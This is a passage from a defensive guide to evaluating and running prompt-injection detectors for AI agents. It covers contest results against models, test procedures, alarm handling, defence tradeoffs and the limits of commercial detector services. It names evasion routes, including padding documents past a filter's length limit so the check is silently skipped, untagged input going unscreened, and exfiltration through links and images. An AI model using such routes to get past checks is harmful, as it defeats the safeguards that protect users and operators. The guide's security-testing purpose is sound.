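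*Success* can mean that the detector let the text through, that the agent then did what the attacker wanted, or that the user also failed to notice. Testers can report the success rate per attempt or as the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. These choices give very different numbers for the same detector.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a detector catches each attack with probability d, and an attacker makes m independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is:

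1 − d^m

With 95% detection and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Detection per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 98.8% | more than 99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

Attempts are rarely independent. A detector gives the same text the same score every time, so sending one email 20 times counts as a single attempt. Twenty light rewordings may also all be caught or all be missed, and if that were always so, the attacker's chance would stay at 5%. An attacker who learns from each failure has a higher chance of success than the formula gives. A detection rate from a fixed test therefore can't establish how likely an attacker is to succeed in 20 attempts, so a team needs someone to make those attempts.

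An attack succeeds only if it gets past the detector and the model then obeys it. If the model obeys 2% of the injections that reach it, as assumed for the invented assistant, each attempt has a 5% × 2% = 0.1% chance of succeeding. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 2%, compared with a 64% chance that at least one injection gets past the detector. The 2% estimate is too low if the injections that evade the detector are also the ones the model is most likely to obey.

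### A public competition

The largest recent set of attacks written by people comes from a contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. The contest tested models, not detectors, but its rules show how much depends on the choices above.

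Participants could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But participants could write only one text per attempt and couldn't follow up on the agent's reply. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final message.

By attempt, success ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other ways of counting give other pictures:

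- Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. The requirement to hide it from the user roughly halved the success rate.
- Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Over all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but 12.8% of submissions did.
- Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, yet participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

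The last figure also shows that the attempts were far from independent. Twelve thousand attempts over 37 scenarios is about 324 each. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, or 30. They broke 13, so the successes clustered in the weaker ones. Uneven effort could explain some of this, since participants chose where to attack.

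Successes grew roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's larger predecessor, which collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. More than 60,000 of them succeeded, or about 3.3%, which is close to the later contest's 3.2%, though the rules were different.

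When reusing attacks, it matters which model they originally beat. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 95 publicly released attacks beat Qwen but failed on every closed model. They are convenient for checking that a test runs, but they were deliberately chosen from the weaker attacks. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the same model they had beaten, so one run per attack is not enough.

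Developers have since replaced several of these models, so the rates no longer give a current ranking. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### A test procedure

A team can combine these methods in the following order. The steps that take the least effort come first, so the team can rule out unsuitable detectors before spending time attacking them.

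1. **Write down the requirements.** List the places where outsiders' text enters, the attacker goals that would do real damage at each one, and the highest acceptable false-positive rate. For the invented assistant, that rate is 0.05% per tool output. Decide now what will count as a successful attack, before there are results to defend.

2. **Collect harmless text in its final form.** Save tool outputs from the application's own logs exactly as the detector will receive them, with the same field names, markup, labels and splitting of long documents. Include awkward material, such as security articles and colleagues' requests. The sample-size rule in the section on false alarms gives the minimum number. Divide the data by task or by week, not at random, so that near-identical outputs don't end up in both parts.

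3. **Discard detectors that raise too many alarms.** Set each detector's threshold on one part of the harmless data and measure false alarms on the other. Count stopped tasks as well as flagged outputs. If a detector can't stay under the limit at any usable threshold, its detection rate doesn't matter.

4. **Check what the remaining detectors trained on.** Search any published training data for the test's attacks and for its harmless text. If the developers don't publish the data, prefer attacks that are newer than the detector or that the team wrote privately.

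5. **Plant attacks in replayed tasks.** Run a set of known-good tool calls twice, with and without an attack, and label the outputs that differ. Include each attacked output's clean twin and a harmless look-alike, as in Kale and Vishwanath's tests of probes.

6. **Measure detection at the chosen threshold.** Report it separately for each attacker goal, each tool and each range of document lengths. With 300 different attacks and a detection rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points. Three hundred copies of ten attacks give a much wider one. If the team trained the detector itself, it should also leave out one tool or dataset at a time.

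7. **Attack the whole application.** Give testers the detector, its threshold and a fixed number of attempts per scenario, and let them see the result of each attempt. Record whether the detector flagged the text and, separately, whether the agent obeyed it. Report the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken. If testers fail in all of 40 scenarios after 100 attempts each, up to about 7% of similar scenarios could still fall to the same effort.

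8. **Save everything and repeat it after changes.** A new model, a new tool, a changed output format or an updated detector can each move the error rates. The replayed tasks and fixed attacks can run automatically every time. The adaptive attacks need fresh work, because the ones saved from the last round are now fixed attacks too.

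## Running a detector and acting on its alarms

Even after passing its tests, a detector only produces scores. The team has to decide where to run it, which threshold to use and what the application does with text that scores above that threshold.

### Where to screen

Screening an entry point adds delay and false alarms, so a team should start where outsiders can write and planted text could do serious damage. For the invented office assistant, these places are incoming email, documents entering the policy collection and notes the assistant saves. Screening what employees type would mostly add false alarms, but a public chatbot needs to screen user input because any user could be an attacker.

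Exempting an internal source from screening is safe only if outsiders can't write to it. A company mailbox is internal, but outsiders can send email to it, which is how the EchoLeak email arrived. The same condition applies to vendors' advice about trusted sources. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, a guide to Amazon's Bedrock service, suggests that search results from trusted documentation may not need screening, and Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources when its detector raises too many false alarms.

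### What to do after an alarm

| Response | Where it fits | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | A new detector | Attacks go through while nobody reads the log |
| Drop the whole text | Web pages the task can do without | Outsiders can make the assistant skip genuine content |
| Remove a passage | Long documents | Needed content disappears unnoticed, or part of the attack stays |
| Ask the user | Rare alarms that the user can judge | Users approve out of habit |
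| Block one action | Agents with a few dangerous actions | False statements still reach the answer |

It is sensible to start by only logging alarms, although the detector won't stop any attacks during this stage. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends this approach for its own detector, followed by a switch to blocking once the team has studied the logs.

If the application drops the whole text whenever the detector raises an alarm, anyone copied on an email thread could make the assistant skip the thread by adding a line that looks like an attack. The application should therefore tell the user which message it withheld.

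Asking the user works badly when most alarms are false. At the threshold chosen earlier, the assistant raises about 100 false alarms and 12 true ones a day, so eight in nine questions to users would be about harmless text. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) says that users start to ignore or bypass a detector when its false-positive rate exceeds about 1%, but it attributes this to operators' reports and gives no data. The question should describe the action, because an employee can easily say whether they meant to forward mail to an outsider but may not know whether a passage is a prompt injection.

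Blocking specific actions usually disrupts the user least. For example, after an alarm the assistant can keep reading and drafting, but for the rest of the session the application refuses to send mail outside the company or save memories.

### Text that goes missing

Tests of defences usually record whether the attack succeeded and whether the task still worked. A defence can do well on both and still discard text that the task needed. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, ICML 2026) measured this loss.

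They planted text in 1,168 inputs so that each way of handling it gives a different output. One task is to list every university in a document, and the planted text asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the planted text answers "California", one that correctly treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The other tasks are counting, translation and editing. *Security* is the share of outputs without the attacker's answer, and *fidelity* is the share in which the model did not ignore the planted text.

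None of the 48 configurations of models, defences and reasoning settings scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but a security of only 47.8%. SecAlign, which trains a model to follow the legitimate instruction, raised its security to 99.3% and lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially trained tokens to the input, ignored far more text:

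| Model and defence | Obeyed the planted text | Ignored it | Processed it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| With SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| With DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| With SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can both obey a text and process it, and some outputs fit no category.

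The fidelity score makes SecAlign look worse than it is. An output that obeys the attack usually counts as not ignoring the text, so undefended models score high partly because they obey attacks. The share of texts processed correctly rose with SecAlign, from 50.2% to 67.0% for the smaller model, but fell with DefensiveTokens.

*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (Hermon et al., 2026) reports 574 examples in which the undefended smaller model obeyed the attack. With SecAlign, the model processed the text correctly in 54% of these examples and ignored it in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, it processed the text correctly in 27% and ignored it in 60%. The paper's figures imply that, in the other 594 examples, the model ignored about 16% of the texts with SecAlign and about 47% with DefensiveTokens, so DefensiveTokens also led it to discard a lot of text that had not hijacked the undefended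 model.

In 252 agent scenarios adapted from InjecAgent, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never obeyed the attack, and their fidelity was between 53% and 73%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 72% for security and 44% for fidelity without a defence. SecAlign raised its security to 98% but lowered its fidelity to 32%. Hermon and colleagues interpret these results as the same tradeoff, but the three closed models scored higher than undefended Llama on both measures. Further training can recover lost fidelity. When the researchers trained a SecAlign model to prefer processing text over ignoring it, the share of planted texts it ignored in editing tasks fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, although the training included no editing. The model still obeyed fewer than 1% of the planted texts.

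The study tested fixed attacks and defences built into models, not separate detectors. But an application that deletes flagged passages causes the same kind of loss. A team can test for this loss by planting harmless sentences that read like instructions and contain a fact the task needs, then checking whether the fact appears in the answer.

Hermon and colleagues also derive a rule for when to remove a suspicious text. If α is the probability that it is an attack, C_fid the cost of removing harmless text and C_sec the cost of letting an attack through, the application should remove it when:

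α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

In the assistant example, where the invented costs are $5 for a false alarm and $100 for a miss, the limit is 4.8%. For a translation service that loses $50 when a sentence goes missing and $10 when an attack spoils a translation, the limit is 83%. The team can estimate α from the share of real attacks among its past alarms with similar scores.

### A fast filter and a slow check

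A slow, careful check is practical if it runs only on the items that a fast filter flags. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 items are attacks, and the filter has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 9,500 attacks and 9,900 harmless items. At one second each, checking these 19,400 items takes 5.4 hours of computing, compared with 278 hours for all 1,000,000.

If the second check catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless items it receives, the application blocks 8,550 attacks and 198 harmless items. The overall detection rate is 85.5% and the false-positive rate is 0.02%. For the assistant, that means about 40 false alarms a day, within its limit of 100.

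The second check's 2% false-alarm rate must come from a test on items that the filter has flagged. If the filter wrongly flags a security newsletter, the second check will probably do the same, especially if both were trained on the same public datasets. If the team had instead measured 2% on ordinary traffic, the second check would wrongly flag 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless items if it read them all. In the worst case, these would include all 9,900 that the filter sends it, and the second check would remove no false alarms.

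Correlation matters much less for detection. If the second check catches 90% of all attacks, the two stages together catch between 85% and 90%, depending on how much their misses overlap. However, an attack that evades the filter never reaches the second check.

Giving the second check different information, such as the user's request or the sender's identity, should make its errors less like the filter's. Goehausen and Sousa's detector combines several classifiers, and they claim that the combination has none of the blind spots of any single classifier. As evidence, they report that agreement between pairs of classifiers was 0.45 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That measure also counts cases where both classifiers are right, so it can't show how often they make the same mistake.

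One two-stage detector handles about 90% of requests in its first stage and sends the rest to a slower second stage. The median delay is 53 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take 571 milliseconds or more. If requests were independent, about 65% of tasks with ten outputs would go through the second stage at least once.

### Commercial services

Azure Prompt Shields, Google Model Armor and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails let a team call a detector without running one. Their documentation describes quite different products:

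| | Azure Prompt Shields | Google Model Armor | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text screened for injection | User prompts, documents and, in preview, an agent's tool outputs | Prompts, responses and text in common document formats | User prompts |
| Documented input limit | 10,000 characters | 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters | None in the prompt-attack guide |
| Detection without blocking | For models, but not agents | Yes | Yes |
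| Documented delay | About 50–100 ms per screening point | No figure in the scaling guide | No figure in the prompt-attack guide |

Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives the Azure limit as up to five documents with a combined 10,000 characters. That page describes Prompt Shields as a preview, so the limit may have changed. However, *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the documentation for a gateway product that calls the service, uses the same figure. The gateway splits longer text and checks the pieces one after another, so a 262,000-character document needs 27 calls. Microsoft adds that its delay figure varies with text length and the number of checks, and that the service can screen a tool's calls and responses only if the tool supports moderation.

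Microsoft's guardrail overview says that an agent's guardrail completely replaces that of its underlying model. If a team gives an agent a custom guardrail that doesn't cover tool outputs, those outputs therefore go unscreened. Microsoft's remedy for false alarms is to switch from blocking to logging, but this option isn't available for agents. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists eight languages that the detector was trained and tested on, and warns that quality may vary in others.

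Google Cloud's Model Armor checks each prompt or response without the conversation history and doesn't decode encoded text. When text exceeds the length limit and the filter finds no match, it returns a result meaning that it skipped the check. An application that looks only for a positive match will treat this as a pass, so an attacker could get past the filter by making a document longer.

AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as user prompts, which excludes indirect injection. With two of Bedrock's methods for calling a model, the Guardrails filter checks only text the developer has tagged as user input, and without tags it checks nothing. A team that wants to screen retrieved documents would have to tag them too, then test whether the filter catches attacks in them.

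These documents give little basis for choosing by accuracy. Google Cloud describes the false-positive risk of Model Armor's three settings only as "very low", "moderate" and "high". AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* reports that the newer version of its filter improved detection of prompt attacks by 30% over the older one in Amazon's own tests, but doesn't give either version's detection rate.

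Lakera Guard, another commercial detector, flagged 12.4% of NotInject's harmless sentences and 17.4% of WildGuard's harmless prompts in tests by Li and Liu, who built PIGuard. Lakera advertises a false-positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. Goehausen and Sousa trace that figure to Lakera's internal benchmark, with calibration for each customer. NotInject is deliberately difficult, so the gap doesn't prove the advertised figure wrong, but a new customer shouldn't expect a rate that low without calibration.

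In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa tested their company's detector on 12,111 texts from 16 public benchmarks and report that it caught 95.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. They rank it first on eight benchmarks. On one, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 88.7%, compared with 82.3% for Lakera Guard at the same false-positive rate. But they trained their detector on other texts from the same benchmarks, an advantage that Lakera Guard may not have had. Fomin's tests showed how much training and testing on the same benchmarks can inflate a detector's scores. Only 12.6% of the 12,111 texts came from collections of indirect injections, and *Gate AI*'s tests didn't cover memory poisoning or adaptive attackers.

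### When a check fails

A hosted detector can time out, reach its request limit or skip a long text. If the application continues anyway, an attacker who can cause the failure gets past the detector, but if it stops, a provider outage stops everyone's work. Google Cloud's *Best practices for scaling and high traffic* suggests temporarily bypassing some checks and logging the failure, while the gateway for Azure blocks the request by default. For an agent, a safer compromise is to let it keep reading and drafting but disable sending, paying and saving memories until the detector works again.

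### Monitoring and retesting

The assistant should raise about 112 alarms a day. If alarms were independent, the daily count would usually stay between about 90 and 135. Real alarms cluster, so the team should use its logs to learn the normal range for each tool. A rise could mean an attack, as AWS notes about blocked events in general, or it could come from a new document template that triggers false alarms. A fall to zero probably means that text is no longer reaching the detector. The team can check this by sending a known test attack through each entry point every day.

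If harmless text has changed, the old threshold no longer gives the intended false-positive rate, and the team should set a new one using recent harmless traffic. The team shouldn't automate this without reviewing the high-scoring items, because a large number of attacks miscounted as harmless would push the threshold up.

Updating the detector can also change the best threshold. When Goehausen and Sousa trained the same detector on five overlapping selections of the same data, the best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. They call this tight clustering, and the F1 score hardly changed. But a team with a much stricter false-alarm limit can't assume that its old threshold will work after an update.

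Alarms don't show which attacks the detector missed, so someone also has to read unflagged text. At the assistant's assumed rates, about eight of 200,000 outputs a day are missed attacks, and a random sample of 1,000 has only a 4% chance of including one. Reviewers will find more missed attacks by reading outputs that scored just below the threshold or came shortly before a payment or an outgoing email. They still need a random sample to estimate the overall miss rate, because the selected outputs aren't typical.

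A provider can change a hosted detector without any action by the customer. Model Armor's limit for injection detection was 2,000 tokens in an early version of its documentation, and Google Cloud warned that accuracy fell on longer inputs, with no error message. The limit later rose to 10,000 tokens and then to 65,536. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* says customers can choose when to adopt new capabilities, which gives them time to test first.

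The team should repeat its saved tests after any such update, and when a tool's output format changes. It should also repeat them when it changes the language model, even if the detector stays the same, because the new model may be vulnerable to more of the attacks that the detector misses. The team can run the old and new versions of the detector together for a few weeks, with only the old one blocking, and read the items on which they disagree.

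### Permissions

Some safeguards limit the damage even when every detector misses an attack. Anthropic advises developers to withhold secrets the model doesn't need, run tools in isolated environments and grant the narrowest possible permissions. The office assistant could be allowed to draft emails but send them only to colleagues, and to read the travel policy but not edit it. Ordinary code enforces these rules, so the text of an email can't change them.

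Willison lists three conditions for data theft, and the easiest to remove is often the way to send data out. The application has to block every route out, including links and images that load from outside servers, since EchoLeak needed no outgoing email. Permissions don't stop a false account number from reaching an employee, so the payment system should check each account against the finance team's records before it releases money.
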